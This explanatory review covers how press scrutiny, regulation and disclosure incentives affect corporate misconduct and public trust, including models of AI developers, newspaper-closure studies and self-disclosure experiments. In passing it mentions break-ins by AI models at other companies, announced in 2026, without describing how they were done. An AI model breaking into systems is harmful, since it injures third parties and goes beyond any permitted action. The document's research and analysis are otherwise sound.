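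In simulations where adoption was worth 0.4 to each side and reliable media were right 90% of the time, safe development broke down when following reliable media cost more than about 0.35 or making a product safe cost more than about 0.25. The inequality would allow a safety cost of up to 0.32 if every user followed reliable media, so the lower limit in the simulations presumably reflects the many users who didn't. As either cost rose, the media had to be more accurate for developers to keep making safe products.

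The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. Of almost 1.2 million starting mixes, 38.6% collapsed, ending with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In one pair of runs, an industry that began with 50% safe developers went through the usual cycles, while one that began with 45% collapsed. In smaller simulated populations, where individuals occasionally switched strategy at random, safe developers and willing users could recover from a collapse. Media scrutiny can therefore be enough to sustain safety in the model, but these results don't show that it usually is.

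### Adding regulators and self-interested media

In that model, reliable media always investigate, whether or not it is worth their while. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025), by many of the same researchers, adds regulators and lets journalists and other commentators either pay to investigate or guess. They gain reputation from a correct verdict and lose some from an incorrect one, but only if users are listening.

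In the model, investigating is worthwhile only if its cost is less than the product of three quantities: the share of users who listen, the chance that a guess would be wrong, and the sum of the reputational reward and penalty. If an investigation costs 5, everyone listens and guesses are wrong half the time, the reward and penalty must add up to more than 10. If only half the users listen, the total must be more than 20. When the reputational stakes were too low, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

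The effect on regulators depended on whom the commentators investigated. Accurate reporting on developers led them to make safe products, which left regulators little reason to pay for enforcement. Reporting on regulators gave them a reason to enforce the rules. The press can thus replace regulation or strengthen it. Replacing it looks risky given the cycles that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found, because regulators might withdraw while reporting was strong and be absent when it weakened.

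Balabanova and colleagues concluded that the cost of investigation was critical and recommended that developers and regulators become more transparent. Publishing records such as the injury logs that Reveal had to collect itself would lower that cost.

The researchers also had two large language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game. Four copies of one model played a regulator, a developer, a user and a commentator. Each received the payoff table and chose between "Option A" and "Option B". The commentators generally investigated when a good reputation was valuable enough. Developers were mostly safe when commentators investigated them, and less safe when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators mostly chose not to enforce, even when commentators were investigating them, which the mathematical model had not predicted.

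These results are only weak evidence about how companies behave. Each game lasted one round, so no player could build a reputation or learn from an earlier scandal. Users almost always adopted the product because the researchers set the payoffs so that even unsafe AI left them slightly better off. The experiment also tested two language models that were given a table of rewards, whereas executives have to guess what the rewards are.

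### Can customers punish the company?

Both models rely on users refusing unsafe products, but the people a product harms are often not its users. The woman Cruise's car dragged was a pedestrian, and the companies that AI models broke into were not necessarily the developers' customers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to the immediate user. If customers care little about harm to other people, a company may lose few sales when a newspaper exposes such harm.

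Some users also cannot refuse the product. An office worker uses the software her employer bought, and a passenger in a town with one ride-hailing service may have no other way home. The share f in the inequality should therefore count only users who see a reliable report, believe it and can act on it. In the example above, these users had to make up more than half of all users, which is a demanding condition for many products.

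After a damaging story, a company may lose employees as well as customers, investors may sell their shares, and officials may suspend a permit. The models leave out most of these losses, so they may understate the effect of exposure on a company that depends on a few scarce engineers or on one regulator's approval.

The model also uses an artificial account of how users get their news. Each user consults one source, which may be wrong but is unbiased. Real users see several conflicting reports, some from outlets that are consistently enthusiastic or hostile. They also hear about investigations without paying for them, which widens the audience for a good report but makes the next one harder to fund. Only field evidence can show how strongly real companies respond to press scrutiny.

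A company can disclose only part of what it knows. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models companies that face the threat of stricter disclosure rules. In the model, companies disclose more than they otherwise would, but mostly just enough to prevent the new rules. In many cases, preventing the rules requires some companies to disclose more than others, so each has a reason to leave the extra disclosure to its rivals. The prospect of press exposure might have a similar effect. A company could publish enough to make reporters lose interest while withholding the figures that would interest them most.

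### Deliberate ignorance

A company can also protect itself by not researching the harm its products might cause. On 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's research into Instagram and teenage girls, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed senior colleagues. He wrote that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues, according to a report by The Verge that DigitPatrox reposted. The email, whose subject line included "privileged and confidential", became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who accuses the company, now called Meta, of misleading the public.

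In an email, Zuckerberg compared Facebook with Apple, which had attracted less criticism. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams Apple for Dodging Teen Health Scrutiny* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* presented the email as an argument for doing less research. The email doesn't show that he made a change, but its timing is good evidence that exposure led him to think about the drawbacks of knowing.

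The L, C and p rule shows why that cost could matter. Take L = 100, C = 150 and an even chance of exposure. A company that knows about a problem loses 100 by disclosing it and 125 on average by concealing it, so it discloses. If it had never investigated, a reporter might still expose the problem and the company would lose 100, but it could truthfully say it hadn't known and so avoid C. Its average loss would be 50. Without internal research for anyone to leak, the chance of exposure might fall to 0.2 and the average loss to 20. If the product turned out to be safe, the company would lose nothing whether it had investigated or not. On these assumptions, the company expects to lose least by not investigating, however large C is.

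Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. In their model, a company decides how much to spend on testing a product, as a drug maker does with a clinical trial, and then whether to reveal the result. An agency sometimes detects concealment and fines the company. They note that the agency can also represent journalists or whistleblowers. Stricter enforcement makes the company less likely to hide bad results, but it also discourages testing.

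Enforcement discourages testing in two ways. It makes hiding a bad result riskier, so a company that had planned to publish only good results has less to gain from running the test. It also makes the public more trusting when investigators find nothing, so a company that has never tested its product benefits from the investigators' reputation. In one of the paper's examples, society did better when enforcement was imperfect and some bad results stayed hidden, because stricter enforcement would have stopped useful research in one market altogether.

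Two former Meta researchers say something like this happened at the company. In written answers to the US Senate, Sattizahn (2025) alleged that Meta's lawyers blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for the company to know the results. According to Sattizahn, lawyers also had researchers change studies to collect less incriminating data, and controlled who inside the company could see the findings. After Frances Haugen's disclosures, they reviewed and edited nearly every report Sattizahn published there.

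Meta said that its changes after Haugen's disclosures were meant to keep its research accurate and high-quality. Savage (2025), the other researcher, disputed this in answers to the Senate, saying that lawyers were not qualified to judge research and that quality control would have meant advising on methods, not banning topics. Outsiders would find the dispute hard to settle, because a study that never took place leaves little for a reporter to find. If the allegations are true, the Journal's series changed what Meta's staff were allowed to learn as well as what the company told the public.

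The simple rule leaves out the drawbacks of ignorance. A company that doesn't test its product can't fix a fault before it hurts someone, and it may face a much larger scandal later. News of a problem at one company can also prompt another to check for it, as OpenAI's announcement did at Anthropic.

The incentive also changes if people blame a company for failing to investigate. If the penalty for not looking were as large as C and the chance of exposure were still one half, the average penalty for ignorance would be 125, the same as for concealment. The company would then do better to run the tests and publish the results. But a reporter would have to show that the company should have looked, which is harder than showing that it hid something it knew.

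## Does press scrutiny reduce corporate misconduct in practice?

Several studies have found that companies break more rules after a local newspaper closes, and fewer after publicity about a neighbouring company's violations. Most of these studies measured companies' conduct, and the few that measured what companies told the public have less consistent results.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

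A rise in violations after a newspaper closes doesn't prove that the closure caused it, because violations can rise for other reasons. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied 33 closures of American daily newspapers, 14 of them between 2007 and 2009. The federal violations in their data rose from 970 in 2006 to 2,587 in 2011. They attribute the first jump, in 2007, to stricter enforcement by the federal workplace-safety agency. Violations also rose where newspapers survived, so comparing counts before and after a closure would overstate its effect.

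Comparing companies that reporters cover with companies they ignore is also unreliable. Reporters look for wrongdoing, so the companies they cover most may have the worst records even if the coverage improves their behaviour.

Researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that changes the scrutiny of some companies but not others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Newspaper closures come close to meeting this condition, because newspapers usually close when they lose readers and advertising, not when local factories become more dangerous.

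Suppose 100 factories in a county that loses its newspaper go from 20 violations a year to 30, while 100 similar factories elsewhere in the state go from 20 to 27. The estimated effect of the closure is three extra violations a year, which is the first group's increase of ten minus the second group's increase of seven. Economists call this method "difference-in-differences". A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give an estimate of ten.

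The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the newspaper had survived. A failing local economy could break that assumption by bankrupting the newspaper and pushing factory managers to spend less on safety.

### What happened after 33 newspapers closed

Local newspapers have few reporters, and they depend on local companies for advertising and on those companies' employees for subscriptions, so it was not obvious that losing one would affect corporate misconduct.

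Heese and colleagues used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties of $5,000 or more from 44 federal agencies. Their sample covers 26,450 violations from 2000 to 2017 at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, shops and mines, belonging to 1,383 listed companies. About seven in ten violations concerned safety at work or on railways, aircraft and roads.

The 33 closures affected 1,357 of these facilities, in 45 counties according to the paper's map or 49 according to its text. One of the newspapers was the Rocky Mountain News in Denver, which had broken a story about fraud at the telecoms company Qwest a year before the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against it. The newspaper closed in 2009, and the researchers compared Denver's facilities in the three years before the closure with the three years from the closure onwards. The comparison group was facilities in the same state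 and year whose county had not lost a newspaper.

After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% relative to the comparison group. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.1% to 2% for violations and 2% to 28% for penalties. The table shows estimates from some of the paper's other comparisons, also converted to percentages.

| Comparison | Violations | Penalties |
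|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +1.1% | +15.2% |
| Counties with only one local newspaper | +3.3% | +45.6% |
| Facilities of the same company in the same year | +1.0% | +15.7% |
| Closely matched pairs of facilities | +0.6% | +10.0% |
| Workplace-safety violations left out | +1.0% | +13.0% |
| Mergers, cuts to weekly printing and moves online counted as closures | +0.8% | +11.2% |

Two of the paper's checks in particular make it less likely that a failing economy caused both the closures and the violations. First, the increase was concentrated at facilities of large companies and of companies that local newspapers had covered heavily. Less prominent companies' facilities in the same counties showed no clear change, although they faced the same economy. Second, facilities in the two groups had followed similar paths before the closures, and the difference grew afterwards. Penalties were about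 11% higher in the year of the closure, 13% higher a year later and 21% higher the year after that. The increase disappeared when the researchers assigned the closures random dates.

Another check used the spread of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers city by city and had no obvious effect on factory safety. Newspaper closures linked to its arrival were also followed by more violations. But its arrival raised the chance of a closure by only about half a percentage point, and even that estimate is uncertain, so this check adds little evidence.

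### What the figures of 1.1% and 15.2% measure

The way Heese and colleagues measured the two outcomes could account for almost all of the gap between the two figures, though they suggest the gap means that violations became much more serious.

Most facilities have no violations in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to each figure before taking its logarithm. On this scale, when a facility goes from no violations to one, its violation figure rises by 0.69. If that violation brings a penalty of $15,375, the median in the sample, the facility's penalty figure rises by 9.64, about 14 times as much.

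The two main estimates are 0.0106 for violations and 0.1519 for penalties, a ratio of about 14. Extra violations of ordinary seriousness would produce almost exactly this ratio.

The scale also makes 1.1% a poor measure of how much violations rose. If each extra violation was a facility's only one that year, 0.0106 corresponds to about 1.5 extra violations a year per 100 facilities, which is nearly a tenth of the average of 16. This estimate is rough, partly because a few facilities with very many violations raise the average. But it suggests that closures increased the number of violations by more than 1.1%, and perhaps had little effect on their seriousness.

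### Financial advisers

*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) covered many more closures, 247 local newspapers in 205 counties, and followed 946,717 American financial advisers from 2009 to 2019. Its measure of misconduct included settling a customer's complaint, losing a job over alleged wrongdoing and receiving a penalty from a regulator.

Advisers in counties that lost a newspaper became 19.28% more likely to commit misconduct, relative to the average rate. Misconduct is rare in any one year, so the absolute increase is small. If five advisers in 1,000 would normally have committed misconduct, about six would have done so after a closure. The effect was larger in counties with more elderly people, minority residents and people with little education.

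Li and colleagues also found that, after a local newspaper closed, misconduct had less effect on whether advisers left their jobs. This supports the idea that newspapers deter wrongdoing by making the consequences worse for the wrongdoer. The national press rarely covers individual advisers, so the local newspaper may be the only one that would report an adviser's misconduct to her clients and neighbours.

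### Detected and actual misconduct

Like the research on corporate fraud, these studies miss undetected cases. Newspaper closures may also affect detection as well as conduct. Suppose a county's factories commit 100 violations a year and inspectors find one in five, or 20. After the newspaper closes, the factories commit 120 violations, but inspectors no longer learn of problems from its articles and find only one in six. The official record would still list 20 violations, despite the increase.

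The opposite mistake is also possible. If inspectors made more visits because the newspaper had closed, they might find 24 of the same 100 violations, and the factories would appear to have become worse. Heese and colleagues checked for this in the federal workplace-safety agency's records and found no significant change in its inspections after closures. They consider their estimates a lower limit, which is reasonable if closures made violations harder to detect. But they checked inspections by only one of the 44 agencies, and the number of visits doesn't show how thorough each one was.

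Li and colleagues compared different types of misconduct, and counties where fraud was more or less likely to come to light. They concluded that advisers really had behaved worse after newspapers closed. Newspapers also publish advice on checking an adviser's background, so without them some clients may not realise they have anything to complain about, and the recorded increase in misconduct would then understate the real one.

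### Publicity about dangerous workplaces

Evidence on workplace safety comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects American workplaces. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The agency's head called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, which often printed the story. One about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, appeared in the local newspaper the day OSHA issued it.

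Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. An employer with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first qualified for a press release. OSHA did not publicize the threshold, so employers had little opportunity to keep their penalties just below it. Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

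OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so a penalty just above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspections near employers just above the threshold found 0.40 fewer violations, on average, than inspections near employers just below it. To estimate the effect of an actual release, Johnson divided 0.40 by 0.24, the increase in the chance of a release. This gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from the usual 2.3.

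The 73% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end exceeds the usual number of violations. The estimated effect was smaller across all workplaces within 50 kilometres, at 0.66 fewer violations, or about 30%. But that still adds up over many workplaces, and Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release.

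Changes in which workplaces are inspected could distort these results too. Many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so if publicity made the most dangerous workplaces safer, inspectors would visit a different mix of workplaces. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis with inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at nearby workplaces were still lower, though the result was less certain. Serious accidents, which are harder to miss than hazards such as a loose guardrail, also fell.

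The press releases had not named the employers in these results, so the improvement among these employers is evidence of deterrence, although it concerns their conduct and not their disclosures. They may have feared bad publicity or taken a release as a sign that OSHA was becoming stricter.

Johnson found some evidence that publicity itself mattered. Within 10 kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection where unions were strong, but no improvement where they were weak. Fear of OSHA alone should have affected both groups. Johnson argues that workers with more bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

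OSHA's releases also had a larger effect where the local newspaper was small, and small newspapers were more likely to print them. Between 5 and 50 kilometres away, a release led to 1.29 fewer violations per inspection where the main newspaper served few postal areas, compared with 0.42 fewer where it served many.

Johnson's results are strong evidence that publicizing violations can deter other employers, but they don't show how often investigative reporters would find such violations themselves. OSHA's inspectors had already found and proved the violations and written a summary that a newspaper could print the same day. A reporter investigating an unwilling company has to find and prove violations without an inspector's legal powers.

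Publicity may also do little when nobody affected by the news can act on it. Heese and colleagues describe two earlier studies with opposite results. In one, coverage in the British and American press led Russian companies to improve their governance, apparently by pressuring the companies and Russian regulators. In the other, coverage of executive pay in the United States did not lead companies to change it.

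### Newspapers and toxic emissions

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. A newspaper can therefore look up a local plant's emissions without a leak or an inspector's report. *Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018) compared the register with newspaper coverage from 1996 to 2009.

Newspapers were more likely to cover plants near their headquarters, and plants with more newspapers nearby reported lower emissions. The second result is not conclusive, because places with many newspapers may also differ in wealth, politics or industry. Campa also followed plants over time and found that makers of consumer goods cut their emissions by 29% after newspapers covered them, relative to plants that newspapers had not covered. Emissions in the two groups had followed similar trends before the coverage.

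Nearby newspapers were linked to lower emissions only in industries that make consumer goods. Shoppers can refuse to buy a polluter's paint, but they rarely know who supplied the chemicals in it. As with unions in Johnson's study, the effect seems to depend on an audience that can harm the company.

Coverage was rare even with a public register. In Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*, Campa said that only 4% of the top 20 polluters in each state had received any. Stories about so few plants could do little to reduce total emissions directly. Any larger effect would have to come from plants cutting emissions for fear of coverage, which Campa called the "threat of coverage" in an early version of the research.

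Heese and colleagues used the same register to study 862 of the facilities in their sample and found that toxic releases rose by about 18.3% after a newspaper closed. Unlike their main analysis, this result doesn't depend on a regulator catching and fining companies. But like Campa's study, it relies on companies to estimate and report their own emissions. A plant that expects a newspaper to check the register has a reason both to pollute less and to underreport its emissions. A fall in reported releases after coverage could reflect either response, and a rise after a newspaper closes could mean that plants polluted more or that they reported more honestly.

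Outsiders can obtain records by request as well as from a register. *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution* (Cordis, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that reported emissions fell when states introduced or strengthened laws that let the public request government documents. Requests to state environmental agencies rose, and emissions were lower where people made more of them. The researchers also compared pairs of facilities on opposite sides of state borders, which makes it less likely that regional differences explain the result. People other than journalists also made requests, so the study concerns the value of accessible records more than that of newspapers.

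### Do companies change what they disclose?

Accounting research offers more direct evidence about disclosure, because misstated accounts mislead their readers. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* examined two regional bureaus of national newspapers. After one of them, the Wall Street Journal's Boston bureau, closed in 2009, local companies became more likely to misstate their accounts. The increase came from material misstatements, which are large enough to matter to investors.

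After The New York Times opened a bureau in Nashville in 2020, local companies became less likely to misstate their accounts, but the improvement came from fewer immaterial errors. The study's explanation is that companies made minor changes to satisfy a general-interest newspaper and left the serious problems alone, while reporters at a business newspaper had been a check on serious misreporting.

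That is plausible, but two cities are not enough to establish it. The Journal closed its bureau during a financial crisis, and the Times opened one during a pandemic. Closing a bureau may also have a different effect from opening one, whatever kind of newspaper runs it. Reporters in Boston had years to build sources, while a new bureau may need time before companies have much to fear from it.

Companies also seem to disclose more when a local newspaper closes. A 2021 study by Min Kim and Roger White, described in W. P. Carey Magazine's *Extra, extra*, compared companies in cities where newspapers had closed or laid off many staff with similar companies in nearby cities. Companies with at least half of their operations near a closed newspaper increased their voluntary disclosures, such as press releases and performance forecasts, by a quarter. They also became about a tenth more likely to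 pay dividends and raised the amounts they paid by about a tenth.

Local newspapers give companies free publicity, which attracts investors. A company that loses this publicity has to promote itself, so it may issue more press releases even if press scrutiny makes companies more open. A count of press releases doesn't show whether they contain any bad news, and the same company could issue more forecasts while no longer mentioning its accidents.

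Other evidence suggests that the extra material does not fully replace what newspapers provided. Kris Allee, Ryan Cating and a colleague compared the share of local jobs in newspaper publishing with the quality of financial information about local companies. According to the University of Arkansas' *Local Newspaper Coverage Improves Information About Public Companies*, investors had less or worse information where newspapers employed fewer people. Both findings could be true if companies published more information but outsiders checked less of it.

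All three studies of disclosure concern information for investors, not for people a product might injure. Companies have to correct material misstatements in their accounts, so researchers can count the corrections, but they have no similar record of misleading safety disclosures. The argument that scrutiny makes companies more honest about safety therefore relies partly on inference from their conduct. If companies run safer workplaces when they expect publicity, they may also be more careful about what they say.

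### From local plants to software companies

Factory workers live near the reporters who cover their factory. In the newspaper-closure study, misconduct increased mostly in counties with a single local newspaper, where a closure removed most of the local reporting. Reporters from many countries cover a global software company, so it would still face most of the same scrutiny if one newspaper closed. Studying closures would therefore reveal little about how the press affects such a company.

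Kim and White also found that companies whose operations were concentrated near a closed newspaper changed what they disclosed, but multinationals such as Microsoft did not. This may be because multinationals pay little attention to the press, or equally because they had lost only a small part of their coverage.

There is some reason to expect press scrutiny to reduce misconduct at prominent companies, because facilities of large, heavily covered companies accounted for most of the increase in violations after newspapers closed. But government inspectors could also enter those facilities and check them against written rules. Inspectors have no such rules to enforce for much software, so a newspaper would have to discover a problem and also persuade readers that it was one.

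## What does exposure do to public trust?

Exposure tends to lower trust in the company concerned and can lower trust in companies that did nothing wrong. Whether this is harmful depends on how much trust each company deserved.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a company, while trustworthiness depends on how honest and competent the company is. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be to trust those who deserve it, rather than to trust more. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the company's trustworthiness.

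By this standard, a fall in trust is sometimes an improvement. People who believed that Cruise's car had come to a complete stop trusted the company too much, and the first report of the dragging gave them reason to trust it less. A fall in trust is harmful when the company has been telling the truth, because someone who stops believing an honest manufacturer may ignore its next recall notice.

### How much should one report change a reader's mind?

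Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a company is candid about safety. If the company is not candid, the chance of a damaging news report in any year is 30%. Reporters occasionally get a story wrong, so there is still a 2% chance of such a report if the company is candid.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies like this one, 800 are candid and 200 are not. Reporters publish damaging stories about 16 of the candid companies (2%) and 60 of the others (30%). Only 16 of the 76 companies in the news are candid, so a damaging report should lower the reader's confidence that the company is candid from 80% to about 21%. Of the 924 companies without a damaging report, 784 are candid, so a year without one should raise her confidence only to about 85%.

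Now suppose that companies become more secretive, and the chance of a report about one that is not candid falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

| | Before the secrecy | After the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a damaging report | 76 | 26 |
| Of these, candid | 16 | 16 |
| Reader's confidence after a report | 21% | 62% |
| Companies without a report | 924 | 974 |
| Of these, candid | 784 | 784 |
| Reader's confidence without a report | 85% | 80% |

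When companies become more secretive, a reader learns less from both a critical story and the absence of one. Most of the few stories that still appear wrongly accuse candid companies, so she should go on thinking that an accused company is probably candid. A year without a story hardly changes her view, because nearly every company has one. Secrecy therefore helps misleading companies by preventing stories and by making the remaining ones less convincing. It also deprives candid companies of the small gain in confidence they would have earned from a clean record.

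The reader's average confidence across all 1,000 companies is 80% in both columns. Good reporting shifts a well-informed reader's trust from companies that are less likely to deserve it to those that are more likely to, without making her more suspicious overall. If she had started out too trusting, say 95% sure when only 80% of companies were candid, good reporting would also rightly lower her average confidence.

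If a second newspaper investigates independently and reaches the same conclusion, the reader's confidence should fall from 21% to below 2%. If it has merely rewritten the first newspaper's story, her confidence should stay at 21%. Readers who count every repetition as new evidence will become far too suspicious.

The calculation shows which way a reader's confidence should move and why secrecy matters. Readers can't use it to work out how much trust a particular company deserves, because nobody knows the true probabilities for any real industry.

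### Why polls are hard to interpret

A poll on whether people trust "AI companies" measures average trust, which can fall by the same amount whether people get better or worse at judging which companies are candid. Suppose the public trusts ten developers, only five of which are candid. Average trust halves if exposures lead people to stop trusting the five that misled them, but it also halves if people confuse the names and stop trusting the five candid ones. To tell these outcomes apart, a pollster would have to ask about each company by name and have separate evidence of how candid each one was.

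Comparing polls from before and after a scandal doesn't isolate the effect of reporting. The July 2026 announcements about break-ins by AI models came from the companies, and the Wall Street Journal's story about Gemini followed some weeks later. A change in trust between June and October could reflect the break-ins, the companies' announcements, the newspaper's reporting or something unrelated. Separating these requires comparing people who read a particular account with similar people who did not, which experiments can do by choosing at random who reads what.

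### Confessing before someone else tells

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts about themselves before their opponents do, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments on the tactic, in 1993, in which mock jurors found defendants more credible and less guilty if the defendants had volunteered the damaging evidence. In 2005 Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested the idea on an organisation in a crisis and found that self-disclosure made the organisation more credible.

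Such experiments help to measure C, the extra harm that a company suffers for having hidden a problem.

Fennis and Stroebe ran three such experiments with Dutch students (*Softening the blow*, 2014). Within each experiment, all the students read about the same problem, but some read that the company had revealed it and others that an outsider had. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied whether the company had a good or a poor reputation.

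| Students | The problem | Who exposed it, if not the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | A cholesterol drug could cause headaches | A drug-safety agency | 59% ordered a free health CD-ROM from the company after self-disclosure, and 13% after exposure |
| 71 | A chemical company polluted the Rhine | An environmental group | Trust averaged 2.81 out of 5 after self-disclosure, and 2.54 after exposure |
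| 74 | An insurer rejected valid claims | A news outlet | Self-disclosure raised trust only if the insurer had a poor reputation |

The first result is striking because it concerns what the students did, not just what they thought. But it is very uncertain, because with only 65 students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points. Ordering a free disc is also a much smaller commitment than taking the company's drug.

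In the second experiment, as in the third, self-disclosure helped only a company with a poor reputation. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that readers do not expect candour from such a company and so give it more credit when it is candid. If someone else reveals the problem, readers may also suspect that a disreputable company was hiding it. For a company with a good reputation, the source of the news made no detectable difference, so on this evidence C may be close to zero for the companies that people already trust most. With groups this small, though, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

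Larger samples have produced smaller effects. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments on 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students. The students read about a politician who had accepted a donation from a banned source, or a doctor who had neglected a patient. In the main experiment, students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 3.76 on a nine-point scale when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. Across all six experiments, the correlation between self-disclosure and trustworthiness was 0.13, so self-disclosure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with credibility was 0.09.

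The effect also depends on how the company confesses and how readers receive it. Nguyen and colleagues found in four studies that detailed confessions worked best, while vague or moderately specific ones gave weak and limited protection. This is encouraging for calibrated trust, because a company gains more when it gives readers facts they can check. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that self-disclosure worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

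The evidence is inconsistent on how the type of problem affects the advantage of self-disclosure. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad, Laar and Hegner, 2018), a study of 273 Dutch participants, found that self-disclosure worked better when a product had caused harm than when the company had behaved immorally. Another experiment found the opposite, with no advantage from self-disclosure after a product had caused harm. It is therefore unclear how much of an advantage self-disclosure would give a company whose software had injured someone.

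### Does a confession deserve extra trust?

In all these experiments, the wrongdoing was the same whoever revealed it, so if readers put more trust in a wrongdoer that confessed, they are responding to the confession alone.

It is reasonable to trust a company somewhat more after it volunteers bad news, because it has shown that it will do so at least once. But the confession is good evidence of candour only if the company could have kept the problem quiet. If a reporter tells a company on Monday that she will publish on Thursday, the company gives up almost nothing by announcing the problem on Wednesday. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave a confessor more credit if outsiders had been unlikely to find out. Readers can therefore give the company less credit when the story was about to come out anyway, but only if they know about the reporter's call.

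Fair reporting makes it quite likely that a company will admit a problem before the story runs, because a careful reporter puts her findings to the company before publication, which gives it time to act first. She can help readers judge the company's announcement by stating when she first contacted the company and what it said then.

Some of the trust that confessors gain seems to come from the motives they state. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found that the politician gained further trust by explaining that he had come forward because he didn't want to break the public's trust and because dishonesty was unjust. This added no new facts about the donation, yet it raised his rating from 4.75 to 5.63 in the main experiment. Any company could give the same reasons, including one that had disclosed only part of the problem.

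Companies that disclose a problem first may also weaken the effect of later reporting. An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Mario Pandelaere found that critical reports did less damage if the organisation had already disclosed the problem, as the blogger Dissent explained in *Companies Fare Worse When the Press Exposes Their Problems Before They Do* (2016). That benefit is fair when a company discloses everything, but after a partial disclosure it could lead readers to dismiss the more serious facts as old news.

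Despite these advantages, companies often stay silent. Claeys (2017), in *Better safe than sorry*, notes that they fear legal liability and do not want to draw attention to a problem that might otherwise go unnoticed. *How to tell the crisis* describes long-standing tension between companies' lawyers and their crisis teams, who favour quick and full disclosure. The experiments cannot show which side is right about a company's overall interests, because they compare confession with exposure and omit cases where nobody finds out.

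### Companies that did nothing wrong

A scandal at one company can make people trust other companies less. Giannetti and Wang (2015), in *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation*, studied 704 cases of financial misrepresentation by American companies between 1980 and 2009. They compared the number of frauds revealed in each state with survey data on whether households there owned shares.

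Households became less likely to own shares after frauds came to light at companies based in their state. They sold shares in honest companies as well as fraudulent ones. Even households that had never owned shares in a fraudulent company reduced their holdings, so losses from the fraud do not fully explain the reaction.

A weak local economy could both bring frauds to light and lead families to sell shares. To isolate the effect of the frauds, Giannetti and Wang used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to expose problems that Andersen had missed. More frauds were therefore likely to come to light in states with more Andersen clients, whatever the condition of their economies. A one-standard-deviation increase in frauds revealed for this reason made a household 7 percentage points more likely to leave the stock market.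 This estimate assumes that having many Andersen clients affected local investors only through those frauds, but Andersen's own disgrace might also have worried people whose local companies had relied on it.

Giannetti and Wang also compared households in the same state and year, which faced the same local economy but had lived through different numbers of scandals. A one-standard-deviation increase in lifetime exposure to local fraud lowered the chance of owning stocks by 4% and the proportion of wealth held in stocks by almost 10%, relative to the average. Families that avoid honest companies as well as fraudulent ones can miss out on large returns over the years.

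Giannetti and Wang argue that this was a loss of trust in the stock market rather than a sensible reassessment of risk, partly because households also sold shares in distant companies and unrelated industries. That argument is only partly convincing. A local fraud is weak evidence about a distant company's honesty, but it shows that auditors and regulators can miss fraud, and they check distant companies too. Some general loss of trust may have been justified, though the study can't show how much.

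News coverage can also spread blame to other companies in an industry. A 2012 study of 45 American toy companies found that many received negative coverage even though they had not recalled any toys. That result may not apply everywhere. FORRT's *Managing the Message*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one replication, on data breaches, which had mixed results.

People may be especially quick to generalise about AI. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Most of the experiments were about government services, and some used real news articles. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged whether a different algorithm or official was likely to make one too. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

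Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how people classify algorithms. In a separate survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human workers. On a seven-point scale, human workers averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. People tend to see members of a group they don't belong to as all alike, so one algorithm's failure seems to them stronger evidence about the rest.

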